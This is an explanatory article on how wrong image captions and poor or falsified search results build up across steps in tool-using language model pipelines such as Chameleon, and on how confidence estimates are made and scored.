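# How errors from search results and image captions build up in tool-using language model pipelines, and what they do to confidence estimates

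## What is a search-and-caption pipeline, and what does its confidence mean?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word or word-piece should come next. It cannot look anything up by itself, and most models in wide use in early 2023 could not take a picture as input. Engineers worked around both limits by connecting the model to tools. A search engine returns passages from the web, and an image captioner, a separate and usually much smaller model, turns a picture into a sentence. The resulting system is called a pipeline. It answers a question in several steps, called modules, each of which may call a model or a tool and pass its output on.

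In a pipeline with a captioner and a search engine, the language model reasons over text that other programs produced. If a caption describes the wrong object, or a search result is about a different subject, nothing marks the text as faulty, and later steps may treat it as true. The pipeline can then give a wrong answer and still report 95% confidence in it. Research on how such errors combine, and on whether a confidence figure can reflect them, is new. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and in agents, systems in which a model plans and calls tools over many steps. They found almost no work on agents from before 2024. The usual methods for estimating confidence, and for scoring those estimates, were developed earlier for single questions with single answers.

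### One question through Chameleon

*Chameleon* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline that is still a useful example because its modules pass each other text that a person can read. For ScienceQA, a set of illustrated school science questions, Chameleon has seven modules and a planner that chooses among them.

One second-grade question about materials is "Which property do these two objects have in common?" The options are (A) hard and (B) bendable, and the picture shows a jump rope and a pair of rubber gloves, with their names printed in the image. Lu and colleagues included this question and the earlier modules' outputs in one module's prompt, as a demonstration for the language model to imitate. The demonstration shows everything that module receives as input in one place, though it is not a log of a live run.

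The planner, a language model (ChatGPT or GPT-4), runs first. Its prompt contains the question, the options, metadata such as the grade and whether there is an image, a short description of each module, and a few worked examples. It outputs a list of module names. A plan that used every module in the demonstration would run the image captioner, text detector, knowledge retrieval, query generator, Bing search, solution generator, and answer generator, in that order. Real plans are shorter. With GPT-4, they averaged 3.40 modules, only 11% of questions led to a Bing search, and plans rarely combined a search with knowledge retrieval. If a plan does not end with the solution generator and the answer generator, Chameleon discards it and runs only those two.

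The captioner and the text detector turn the picture into words. The captioner, an off-the-shelf model limited to very short descriptions, returns "A pair of scissors next to a pair of scissors", though the picture contains no scissors. The text detector does better, returning "jump rope" and "rubber gloves", each with the coordinates of the box where it found the words.

In knowledge retrieval, a language model writes background information from what it learned in training and, despite the name, retrieves nothing from outside sources. In the demonstration, this background identifies the two objects as rubber gloves and rain boots, which is half wrong, and adds that both are bendable, which reveals the answer.

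Next, the query generator writes a search phrase. Its demonstration prompt contains a question about rubber gloves and rain boots, followed by the query "Common material properties of jump rope and rubber gloves". The query belongs with the jump-rope question and the rain-boots background belongs with the other question, so the two demonstrations seem to have been mixed up. Bing search then returns the top three responses to the query. The response printed for the jump-rope question is about latex, vinyl and nitrile as materials for disposable gloves, which is not relevant to jump ropes or bending.

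The solution generator, a language model, receives all of this, writes out step-by-step reasoning and ends with a letter. Its instructions don't allow it to decline; if the answer is not among the options, it must pick the most likely one. The reasoning in the demonstration solution is that both objects bend and rubber gloves are not hard, so the answer is B. The answer generator then uses fixed rules, with no model, to extract that conclusion and match it to the most similar option.

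B is correct, but only one of the four pieces of evidence, the detected text, was both accurate and relevant. The caption mentions scissors, which are hard, so taken at face value it favours the other option. The demonstration solution never mentions scissors, so a model that imitates it learns to write a clean argument whatever the caption contains.

The bookkeeping behind these steps is simple. Write x for the question with its attachments, c for a shared store called the cache, M for a module and y for its output. At step t:

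```
y(t) = M(t)( x(t−1); c(t−1) )
x(t) = update_input( x(t−1), y(t) )
c(t) = update_cache( c(t−1), y(t) )
```

Each module reads the current question and the cache, and its output then updates both. The last module's output is the response to the user. The question changes mainly when a tool rewrites part of it, as when a table tool cuts a long table down to the relevant rows. Captions, detected text, background knowledge and search results go into the cache, so on ScienceQA the question changes little while the cache grows.

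The cache stores text with no record of its reliability. After the first few modules have run, it holds "a pair of scissors" and "jump rope" with nothing to show whether one is more reliable than the other. The captioner considers four candidate captions at a time during its search, but it passes on only one and drops the others along with their scores. The language-model modules also pass on a single version, because they run at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model write its most likely text instead of sampling. The planner writes the whole plan before any module runs, so it can't change the plan when a result looks odd.

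Every tool that Chameleon uses on ScienceQA is an evidence tool, meaning that it returns information without indicating whether it is right or relevant. For a different benchmark, on table arithmetic, Lu and colleagues added modules that check and run Python code. These are verification tools, whose output can expose a mistake, since a faulty program may fail when it runs. No ScienceQA module checks captions in this way.

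Chameleon is a 2023 design. Many current systems pass the image directly to a model that accepts images, so they don't need a caption. They also search in loops, choosing each new query based on the previous results, whereas Chameleon fixes its plan in advance.

### The ScienceQA questions

*Learn to Explain* (2022) introduced ScienceQA as a test of reasoning that draws on both text and images, partly because existing datasets lacked annotations that explain the answers. Pan Lu led that work and was first author of the Chameleon paper a year later. The dataset has 21,208 questions in natural science, social science and language science from IXL, an online learning platform for schools. Of these, 12,726 are for training, 4,241 for validation and 4,241 for testing. Published accuracy figures normally refer to the test questions.

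Images accompany 48.7% of ScienceQA questions, so a captioner has nothing to do on the rest. GPT-4 also planned a web search for only one question in nine, so relatively few questions use both tools. This limits ScienceQA as a worked example, and it is one reason why evidence about search errors has to come largely from text-only tasks.

Every question is multiple choice, with two to five options, and 52% have just two. Random guessing therefore gets 39.83% right. This format makes answers easy to score as right or wrong, but it also makes lucky answers common. A pipeline that has lost all useful information about a two-option question will still be right half the time, so its confidence should be 50% rather than zero.

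### Three ways to obtain a confidence

Confidence here means the probability a system assigns to its answer being correct. Chameleon, as published, outputs an answer option without a probability, so anyone who wants one has to add a way to produce it.

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for one. This is called verbalized confidence, and the model states a number in its reply, such as "B, 90%". In Chameleon, this would take one more line in the solution generator's prompt. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared these stated numbers with the models' internal probabilities for their answers. They tested models fine-tuned on human feedback, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, on three text-only question sets. The stated numbers usually matched actual accuracy better than the internal probabilities did, often with half the calibration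 error (defined below).

That finding only compares two signals, and the better one may still be poor. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, those with 3 to 9 billion parameters, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt simply requests a percentage, whether or not the answer is right. Because their stated confidence hardly varies, it can't be used to tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

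Self-consistency estimates confidence by counting how many sampled answers agree, instead of using the model's stated confidence. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* to raise accuracy. They sampled many reasoning paths for the same question, usually 40, and took the most common final answer. With the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a text-only set of school arithmetic problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also found that the share of samples agreeing with the most common answer correlated with accuracy on the same problems, and proposed using that share as an uncertainty estimate. If 34 of 40 samples end in B, the confidence in B is 0.85.

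Wang and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to its reasoning paths, after adjustment for length, were nearly the same from path to path. Those probabilities therefore did little to separate good solutions from bad ones, which is a reason to count votes instead. They hypothesize that voting works because correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers.

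With k options, the winning share can never be less than 1/k, so self-consistency confidence cannot fall below 50% on the two-option questions that make up half of ScienceQA. The confidence also depends on which steps are resampled. Rerunning only the solution generator, at a temperature above 0, produces 40 arguments that all start from the same cached caption and search results. If the caption mistakes a jump rope for scissors, all 40 start from that error, so they are not independent judgments about the image. Rerunning the whole pipeline lets the evidence vary too, but it takes far more computation and helps only to the extent that the captioner and search engine return something different each time.

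Entropy, the third approach, measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when all are equally likely. A language model produces a probability distribution over the next token (a word or word-piece) at every position, so token entropy can be calculated from a single run with almost no extra computation if the model's owner exposes the probabilities.

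Entropy over exact wordings can overstate a model's uncertainty, because different wordings can mean the same thing. Suppose ten samples answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" three times and "The capital of France is Paris" twice. The entropy over these wordings is about 1.03, which suggests serious doubt even though all ten give the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn et al., 2023) proposes semantic entropy instead. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, adds up the probability within each group, and computes the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question, as judged by another language model. The ten Paris samples form one group, so their semantic entropy is zero. If two of the ten had been "Lyon", it would be about 0.50.

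*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 30 combinations of models and text-only question sets, with ten samples per question. The method told right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.790 (a score explained below, on which 0.5 is chance), against 0.691 for entropy over wordings. A simpler version, which ignores token probabilities and uses only the share of samples in each group, did about as well. This version suits commercial models that return only text.

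The researchers withheld the reference passages that come with some of these question sets, because with the passages the models made too few mistakes to study. They therefore measured uncertainty about a model's own knowledge, not about a passage that a search engine has just supplied. They also state that the method targets answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample, and that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

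Semantic entropy is less useful on multiple-choice questions than its reputation suggests. The meanings are the options, so grouping the final answers by meaning amounts to counting votes. On two-option questions, the simpler version of semantic entropy depends only on the winning share and falls as the majority grows, so it ranks questions in the same order as self-consistency. For example, 34 votes out of 40 gives an entropy of 0.42. The two measures differ more usefully when the output is free text, as with search queries and open-ended questions. Entropy is also not a probability, so it must be converted before it can be compared with a rate of correct answers.

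### Scoring a confidence estimate

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its rate of correct answers. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right, and the same should hold for every other confidence level it uses.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a pipeline's confidence is from its accuracy. Answers are grouped by similar confidence, and ECE is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. Suppose a pipeline gives ten answers at 90% confidence, of which seven are right, and ten at 60%, of which six are right. The gap is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

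Lin and colleagues caution that the choice of grouping can change the result. Suppose eight of the 60% answers were right instead of six. That group would be underconfident by 0.20 and the other overconfident by 0.20, so the ECE would be 0.20. If the two groups were merged, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75, and the ECE would drop to zero even though no answer or confidence had changed.

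A more basic weakness is that confidence scores can be calibrated without being informative. Thirteen of the original twenty answers were right, so a system that gave every answer 65% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its scores would be useless for deciding which answers to trust, because right and wrong answers would get the same score.

AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the confidences, and 1 is perfect while 0.5 is chance level. The example has 13 × 7 = 91 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 28 pairs, lower confidence in 18, and the same confidence in 45, so AUROC is (28 + 22.5)/91,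 or about 0.55. With a constant confidence of 65%, every pair is a tie and AUROC is exactly 0.5.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A lower score is better. The score depends on both calibration and separation, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The table applies all three measures to the same twenty answers.

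| Confidence attached to the two groups of ten | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% (as first stated) | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 65% and 65% (the average accuracy) | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 70% and 60% (each group's own accuracy) | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |

The uninformative constant beats the original system on both ECE and the Brier score. The original does carry a little information, since its 90% answers are right somewhat more often than its 60% answers, but its overconfidence worsens the Brier score more than that information improves it. In the last row, lowering 90% to 70% removes the overconfidence without changing the order of the confidences, so the AUROC stays the same. Adjusting the numbers this way repairs calibration, but it can't make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones unless it also changes their order.

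With GPT-4, Chameleon answered 86.54% of the ScienceQA test questions correctly, so a version that reported 87% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of less than 0.01. But its accuracy on questions with an image was 77.64%, so for those questions 87% would be too high by more than nine percentage points.

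## Where do wrong captions and poor search results come in?

An error can enter a search-and-caption pipeline before any evidence arrives, when the planner picks the wrong tools or the query generator writes a poor search phrase. The evidence itself may also be flawed, as when a search result is irrelevant or false, a caption misdescribes the picture or omits the detail that matters, or the text detector misreads a label. Even with good evidence, the reasoning step can go wrong. Lu and colleagues printed three ScienceQA questions that Chameleon got wrong with GPT-4, along with the modules' outputs. They picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each mistake is.

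### Choosing tools and writing queries

One of the three failures was on a second-grade question, "Which property matches this object?", with the options (A) stretchy and (B) yellow. The planner called the captioner and then the solution and answer generators, with no other tools in between. The caption was "A colorful kite is being flown in the sky." From this, the solution generator reasoned that kites are usually nylon or polyester, which don't stretch, and answered yellow, but the correct answer is stretchy.

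Lu and colleagues attribute this failure mainly to the plan, which left out the text detector and knowledge retrieval. The jump-rope picture, like those in similar ScienceQA questions, has the object's name printed in it, so the text detector might have supplied that name. The plan was already fixed, so no later module could call the detector.

A poor query contributed to a wrong answer on a third-grade question about Death Valley, a desert in California. Option A describes its ecosystem as having dry, thin soil and many types of organisms, and option B as having little rain and only a few types. The query generator wrote "Characteristics of Death Valley ecosystem", which is on topic but doesn't mention the number of species, where the options conflict. Bing's top result was about why tourists visit, and it mentioned canyons, hot summers and Native American ways of life. The solution generator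 then stated that deserts support only a few types of organisms and chose B. The correct answer is A, and Lu and colleagues cite a US Geological Survey page on the many species that live in Death Valley.

They blame the vague query, but the search result they print does not contain the false statement about organisms. The language model added that statement to fill a gap the search left, so a better query would have fixed only part of the problem.

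### Irrelevant and false search results

The Death Valley passage was irrelevant to the question. A false passage could do more harm. For example, a page claiming that almost nothing lives in Death Valley would have directly supported option B. None of the three printed failures involves a false page. The evidence on false results comes from text-only experiments in which researchers deliberately insert them.

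In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 418 factual questions and unlimited web searches. Before the results reached the model under test, another model rewrote them to fit in a plausible wrong answer naturally, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. When the planted answer appeared in the results, the models gave it as their final answer 68.0% of the time on average. The rate was still 56.4% on questions they had answered correctly without any tool in at least two of three attempts. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading the altered results, several switched to Albert II, a monkey that reached space without going into orbit.

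Models adopted less plausible wrong answers less often. They adopted invented names and absurd figures 36.9% of the time, and answers taken from unrelated questions, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, 12.6% of the time. Stronger models did better, but on a subset of the questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still adopted the plausible wrong answer about half the time. They also adopted it on 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching.

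The models abandoned more than half of their correct answers even on facts that never change, so outdated training data can't fully explain the results. It is often sensible for a model to rely on search results over its own memory, since its training data may be out of date.

In that experiment, the rewriting could remove the true answer from the results. *DRNOISE* (2026) keeps all the true evidence available. It runs 100 research tasks over a searchable collection of documents, then adds one false document and runs them again. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4. The test is deliberately harsh because the false document states an answer outright, while the model has to piece the true one together from several records. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) reports a similar drop for GPT-5, from 65.1% to 18.2%, with one false article at the top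 of the search results.

Irrelevant text usually does less harm, and the amount depends on how closely the text resembles an answer. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) rates an irrelevant passage by how likely a model is to attempt an answer from it instead of declining. Adding a highly distracting passage to one that contained the correct answer lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, depending on the model. Weakly distracting passages lowered it much less. A passage about disposable gloves would therefore probably do little harm when the question is whether jump ropes bend.

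Retrieved text can lower accuracy even when nobody has tampered with it. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a small Llama model on fact-checking. The model was right 83.7% of the time with no added text and 77.6% with ordinary retrieved passages. With irrelevant passages, it declined to answer any of the questions, including ones it could answer from memory. Chameleon's solution generator, by contrast, always has to pick an answer.

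### Captions that are wrong or incomplete

The kite caption is an example of misdescription as well as poor planning, since Lu and colleagues also fault the captioner. The scissors caption in the jump-rope demonstration is a clearer example of misdescription. The captioner that wrote both was limited to 16 tokens, or about a dozen words.

Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, reused Chameleon's tools, including the captioner, to study whether a model can learn to use tools from written descriptions without worked examples. They found that the captions were often inaccurate. In the captioner's description, they warned that its output was "potentially inaccurate" and advised against using the module "unless necessary". They didn't test the effect of this warning on its own. It could make the planner call the captioner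 less often, but it couldn't help a later module tell a bad caption from a good one, because it applied to the captioner in general.

A caption can also be accurate but omit the detail needed to answer the question. Chameleon's third printed failure shows this problem with detected text. The picture is a food web, in which arrows between the names of sea creatures show how matter moves as one eats another. The paper prints an unrelated question about gas particles with it, but the solution shows that the real question is which of three organisms' matter eventually reaches the sea cucumber. The text detector returned the names and their positions, but Chameleon has no tool that reads arrows. The solution generator generated an unsupported chain in which the sea cucumber eats the bat star, and answered bat star instead of phytoplankton, the correct answer. A caption such as "a diagram of sea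 creatures" would also have been accurate but omitted the information in the arrows.

In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much useful information captions lose. Their benchmark has 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images: everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages, and scenes relevant to robots. They first removed questions a language model could answer without the image. Then a model described each image in detail without seeing the questions, and a text-only model answered them from the description alone.

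GPT-5 answered close to 98% of the questions correctly when it could see the images. Accuracy was about nine points lower when the text-only model, Qwen2.5 72B, answered from GPT-5's captions. The drop was 5.0 points on shopping pages and 13.8 on the robot scenes. Part of the drop may be due to Qwen, which was slightly less accurate than GPT-5 at answering from captions.

How well a model answers questions about images poorly predicts how well it captions them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model, scored only 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images, but results based on their captions differed by 17.2 points.

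Caption length made a large difference, up to a point. Claude Sonnet 4.5's captions scored 53.8 out of 100 when the prompt asked for a very short caption and 79.0 when it asked for a detailed description. The scale gives partial credit when the text-only model flags a caption that doesn't contain the answer. The very short captions averaged about 21 words across all the models, which is more than Chameleon's captioner could write. Even longer captions, at about 471 words, scored almost no higher than the detailed ones, at about 317 words.

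Giving the model the image along with the caption doesn't fully solve the problem. *GEASS* (Li and Zhang, 2026) tested four small vision-language models, which accept images and text, on 425 photographs. Each photograph had one question about the overall scene, such as whether a giraffe is feeding from a tree, and one about a small object away from the centre, such as a second giraffe lying in a corner. The models answered each question once from the image alone and once with their own caption added. With the caption, average accuracy rose from 65.4% to 70.1% on the scene questions but fell from 70.8% to 63.2% on the detail questions.

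Accuracy on detail questions rose by 5 to 7 points when the caption mentioned what the question was about and fell by 10 to 14.5 points when it didn't, even though the models still had the image. Li and Zhang traced the loss to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the answer. The caption drew attention away from the image, especially from the small object the question was about. When they artificially shifted attention back to the image, the models regained much of the lost accuracy.

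### Misread text

There is little published evidence on misread text in Chameleon, and none of the printed failures results from it. A minor case occurs in the food web, where one label appears to be "plainfin midshipman", the name of a fish, printed over two lines. The text detector returned "plainfin" and "midshipman" as separate labels, so the solution generator received an extra creature name, but this did not affect the answer.

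A similar mistake would matter more in the example Hsieh and colleagues use to explain the pipeline, a question about whether two magnets will attract or repel each other. The text detector has to find the letters that mark the north and south poles. If it misreads the S on one of the facing poles as N, the solution generator can apply the rule about opposite poles correctly and still get the wrong answer.

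### Mistakes in reasoning over good evidence

The answer to the magnet question could also be wrong even if every letter is read correctly. The solution generator receives the letters with their coordinates and has to work out which two poles face each other. If it compares the inner pole of one magnet with the outer pole of the other, it will predict that the magnets attract when they actually repel.

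Lu and colleagues give a clear example of this type of failure from TabMWP, the table-arithmetic benchmark on which they also tested Chameleon. The question was how long a tour bus takes to travel between two stops. A lookup tool correctly reduced the timetable to the two relevant rows. The first bus leaves one stop at 10:15 and reaches the other at 1:00, so the trip takes 2 hours and 45 minutes. But the solution generator subtracted the last departure time, 11:00, from the first arrival time and got two hours. Two hours was not among the options, so the generator answered 2 hours and 15 minutes, without any step to justify the change.

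Verification tools don't catch every such mistake. Another TabMWP question asks whether a table of number pairs is a function, which means each input has only one output. The table pairs 11 with both 10 and 1, so it is not a function. The knowledge module stated the rule correctly, and a language model then wrote a program to apply it. But the program stored the pairs in a Python dictionary, which keeps only one value for each input, so one of the conflicting pairs was lost before the check. The program ran without an error and passed the verifier, and Chameleon answered that the table was a function.

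An accurate search result can mislead a model if it answers a slightly different question. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on text-only search tasks in *Lazy Grounding*. They changed benchmark questions just enough to change the answer, then added true documents about the altered questions to the search collection. For the Death Valley question, such a document could be an accurate page about a different desert with few species. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy on the original questions fell by 5.9 points on average and by as much as 17.3.

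### Chameleon's accuracy and error counts

Chameleon's results on ScienceQA date from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models, but they illustrate how hard it is to measure tool errors. The table compares Chameleon with GPT-4 reasoning step by step without tools.

| ScienceQA test questions | GPT-4 without tools | Chameleon with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 83.99% | 86.54% |
| With text context | 82.65% | 88.27% |
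| With an image | 71.49% | 77.64% |
| With neither | 92.89% | 92.13% |

Some questions, including the one about Death Valley, have both text and an image, so the groups overlap. Chameleon did 10.6 points worse on image questions than on text-context questions. GPT-4 without tools, which had no access to the image, had a similar gap of 11.2 points, so the captioner may not be the cause. The tools helped about equally in both groups. People scored 87.5% on image questions and 89.6% on text-context questions, so the image questions are probably not much harder for someone who can see the picture.

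Lu and colleagues also ran an ablation, disabling one module at a time, on 500 test questions with ChatGPT as the language model. Accuracy fell by 8.4 points without the text detector, 7.8 without knowledge retrieval, 7.4 without Bing search and 6.0 without the captioner.

These drops look too large for a random sample of the test questions. ChatGPT planned a Bing search for only 3% of ScienceQA questions, so disabling search should change at most about 3% of answers. All the tools together improved ChatGPT's accuracy on the full test set by only 1.6 points. Either the 500 questions were not typical or the drops refer only to questions that used the disabled module, but the paper does not explain which.

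Even on an ideal sample, an ablation would measure only a tool's net benefit, the number of answers it corrects minus the number it spoils. A captioner that corrects 60 answers in 1,000 and spoils none would score the same as one that corrects 160 and spoils 100, though the second would be a much greater problem for anyone relying on the pipeline's confidence estimates.

In Li and Zhang's experiment, the net loss in correct answers understates how many errors the captions introduced. One model answered 289 of the 425 detail questions correctly without a caption and about 248 with one, a net loss of about 41. But the captions turned 20.9% of the 289 correct answers, about 60, into wrong ones, so they must also have corrected about 20 others.

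Lu and colleagues took 50 questions that ChatGPT had got wrong without tools and classified the mistakes, sometimes in more than one category. ChatGPT made 32 mistakes in image understanding. On the same questions, Chameleon made 10 when it used ChatGPT and 19 when it used GPT-4. Mistakes in knowledge fell from 37 for ChatGPT alone to 6 for Chameleon with ChatGPT and 3 for Chameleon with GPT-4.

This suggests that the tools repaired many errors, but the sample can't show whether they introduced any. ChatGPT got all 50 questions wrong, so the sample excludes any question that ChatGPT answered correctly but Chameleon got wrong because of a bad caption. Finding such cases would require a second sample, drawn from the questions that ChatGPT got right. The tools may have introduced some errors, since accuracy fell by 0.76 points on questions with neither text nor image (bottom row of the table),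 but a difference that small could easily be chance.

### Where systems still use captions

Leading models now read images directly, but captions are still common in systems that search or store many images. Yang, Liu and colleagues list image retrieval, product recommendation, document processing and agents' long-term memory among the uses of captions.

Captions also let text-only models attempt questions with images. About 43% of the questions in BLUEX, a set of Portuguese-language exam questions, include images. *BLUEX Revisited* (2025) used GPT-4o to caption every image twice, once with the exam question and once without it. The captions written with the question tended to be much shorter, probably because GPT-4o concentrated on the parts of the image relevant to the question.

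An agent's memory often can't benefit from that approach, because the agent may write the caption long before anyone asks the question. *Read Before You Use* (2026) examines 245 stored memories that, with their images, contained enough information to answer a particular question. When captions replaced the images, 60.8% of the memories were still sufficient with one captioning model and 67.3% with another. In one example, the captions didn't identify the seeds a player was holding, and in another, they didn't mention that some dates on a whiteboard were crossed out. *MemEye* (2026) reports that access to the original images improved results more on its own memory questions than on those of earlier benchmarks, so the earlier benchmarks may have understated how much information is lost when a memory keeps only captions.

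## How do errors combine across steps?

The usual way to estimate how often a whole pipeline works is to multiply the success rates of its modules. Suppose a captioner describes the picture well enough 85% of the time, a search returns useful text 75% of the time, and a solution generator answers correctly 95% of the time when the caption and the text are both good. The estimate is 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.95, or about 61%.

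For N steps with the same accuracy p, this product rule gives pᴺ, which falls quickly as N grows. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses it to argue that 99% accuracy per step leaves only a 36.6% chance of getting through 100 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate that a model's chance of success drops to a chosen level s after about ln s / ln p steps. With 99% step accuracy, the chance of success drops to one half after 69 steps, and with 99.9%, after almost 700.

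According to Sinha and colleagues, the rule assumes that one step's success does not affect another's (independence) and that a single failed step ruins the final answer (no recovery). They adopt both assumptions only for illustration, and their own experiments contradict the independence assumption.

Both assumptions are doubtful for a search-and-caption pipeline. If a caption wrongly mentions scissors, the query generator may search for scissors, so one error can cause another. In its jump-rope demonstration, Chameleon reached the right answer from mostly poor evidence.

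A rough match with the product rule is not evidence that the rule holds, because the rule can reproduce any final accuracy if the step accuracy is chosen to fit. *Less Is More* (2026) tested a tool-using agent on a text-only task, answering questions about program code. The agent got 25.0% right, while another design with the same model got 58.3%. The paper suggests that errors compounded, since the agent took 4.8 steps on average and 90% accuracy per step would give roughly 59%. But the 90% is an assumption, and 75% per step would give the observed 25%. The paper acknowledges that it did not isolate the cause.

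### Steps that fail together

Lin and colleagues use a fair coin to show what goes wrong when steps are assumed to be independent. Suppose a pipeline has two steps that must both succeed, and both do so only if a single toss lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% is a perfectly calibrated confidence for each. Multiplying gives 25%, but the pipeline succeeds 50% of the time. Now suppose the second step succeeds on tails instead. A confidence of 50% is still calibrated for each step and the product is still 25%, but the pipeline never succeeds.

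For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the exact formula is

```
P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))
```

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. It is zero when they are independent, positive when the steps tend to succeed or fail together, and negative when one tends to succeed where the other fails. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the added term is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the chance that both succeed is 0.72 and not 0.64. If all anyone knows is that each step works 80% of the time, the answer could be anything from 0.60, when the failures never overlap, to 0.80, when they always coincide.

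Correlated failures make complete success more likely because they fall on the same questions more often. Each step still fails 20% of the time, but the chance that both fail rises from 0.04 to 0.12, so fewer questions have any failure.

Positively correlated errors can raise the chance that every step succeeds above the product of the steps' individual success rates, but *Beyond pass@1* (2026) claims that they lower it. The paper correctly shows that correlation makes the number of failed steps vary more from run to run. It then concludes that runs with no failures become rarer, but this does not follow, because more variation around the same average can also mean more runs with no failures. If one coin toss decides whether two steps both succeed or both fail, the chance of success is 0.50, but the paper's formula puts it at no more than about 0.29.

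The worry behind that claim is reasonable, because an early error can make later steps worse. But this lowers the later steps' own accuracy, and anyone who measures that accuracy in a running pipeline has already counted the damage. The product that is always exact uses conditional probabilities:

```
P(all T steps succeed) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T
```

Here q_t is the probability that step t succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. In the example with correlation 0.5, the second step succeeds 90% of the time after a success and 40% of the time after a failure, which averages to 80%. The probability that both steps succeed is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

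An engineer can estimate q by testing the search engine on queries written from accurate captions. Counting useful results in the logs of a running pipeline instead estimates the overall rate, which already includes queries written from bad captions, so multiplying it by the captioner's accuracy counts the effect of those captions twice.

Using conditional probabilities removes only the assumption that steps succeed or fail independently. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025), which analyses text-only questions that require several linked facts, multiplies them but still counts a run as successful only if every step succeeds.

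### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated whole

Suppose a captioner reports 80% confidence and is right on 80% of those captions, and a search module does the same for its results. Both are calibrated, but their confidence scores don't show whether the bad captions and bad results occur on the same questions. Multiplying the scores gives 64%, but the true rate at which both modules are right could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how much their errors overlap. Recalibrating each module separately can't narrow that range.

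Lin and colleagues derive a formula for the size of the error. Let p_k be the overall success rate of step k, R_(k−1) the chance that all the steps before it succeeded, and ρ_k the correlation between success at step k and a clean record up to that point. Then

```
q_k − p_k = ρ_k · √(p_k(1 − p_k)) · √((1 − R_(k−1)) / R_(k−1))

R_T − p₁p₂…p_T = sum over k = 2 … T of
                 (q₁…q_(k−1)) · (q_k − p_k) · (p_(k+1)…p_T)
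```

The left side of the second line is the true chance that all T steps succeed minus the product of the steps' overall success rates. Each step from the second onward contributes to this difference according to the gap between its accuracy when all earlier steps succeeded and its overall accuracy. If every ρ_k is zero, the product rule is exact.

The last square root in the first line makes long runs harder to predict. It equals 0.5 when 80% of runs are still clean and 2 when only 20% are, so the same correlation makes the gap between q_k and p_k four times as large. Lin and colleagues also give a simple upper limit on the total error (the sum of the absolute values of these gaps). In a 20-step example with 90% accuracy per step, a correlation of about 0.13 is enough to raise that limit above 1, where it is no longer useful.

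The second coin example is no longer a counterexample if a step counts as successful only when the run can still end well after it. Under that definition, the first step fails whenever it makes the second step's failure certain. But nobody can observe this kind of success while the pipeline is running, because it depends on steps that haven't happened yet.

The formula uses the steps' true success rates, but a pipeline that multiplies reported confidences may be using wrong values. Errors in those confidences can offset the error from correlated failures. When failures are positively correlated, the product of the true rates is lower than the pipeline's actual success rate. So if the product of the reported confidences is far too high in that case, at least some of those confidences must be too high.

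### How strong is the dependence?

Lin and colleagues measured dependence in two text-only settings. In one, the open model Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four unrelated questions, either arithmetic problems from GSM8K or general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. The questions in a chain either shared one context or each had a separate one, which made four conditions with 150 chains each.

Errors were detectably correlated in only one condition, arithmetic in a shared context, where the average correlation between two steps was 0.089 (95% interval 0.023 to 0.159). This is weak evidence of correlation, since one marginal result out of four could be due to chance. The design also made strong dependence unlikely, because no question required the answer to another. In a tool-using pipeline, by contrast, a search query may be written entirely from a caption.

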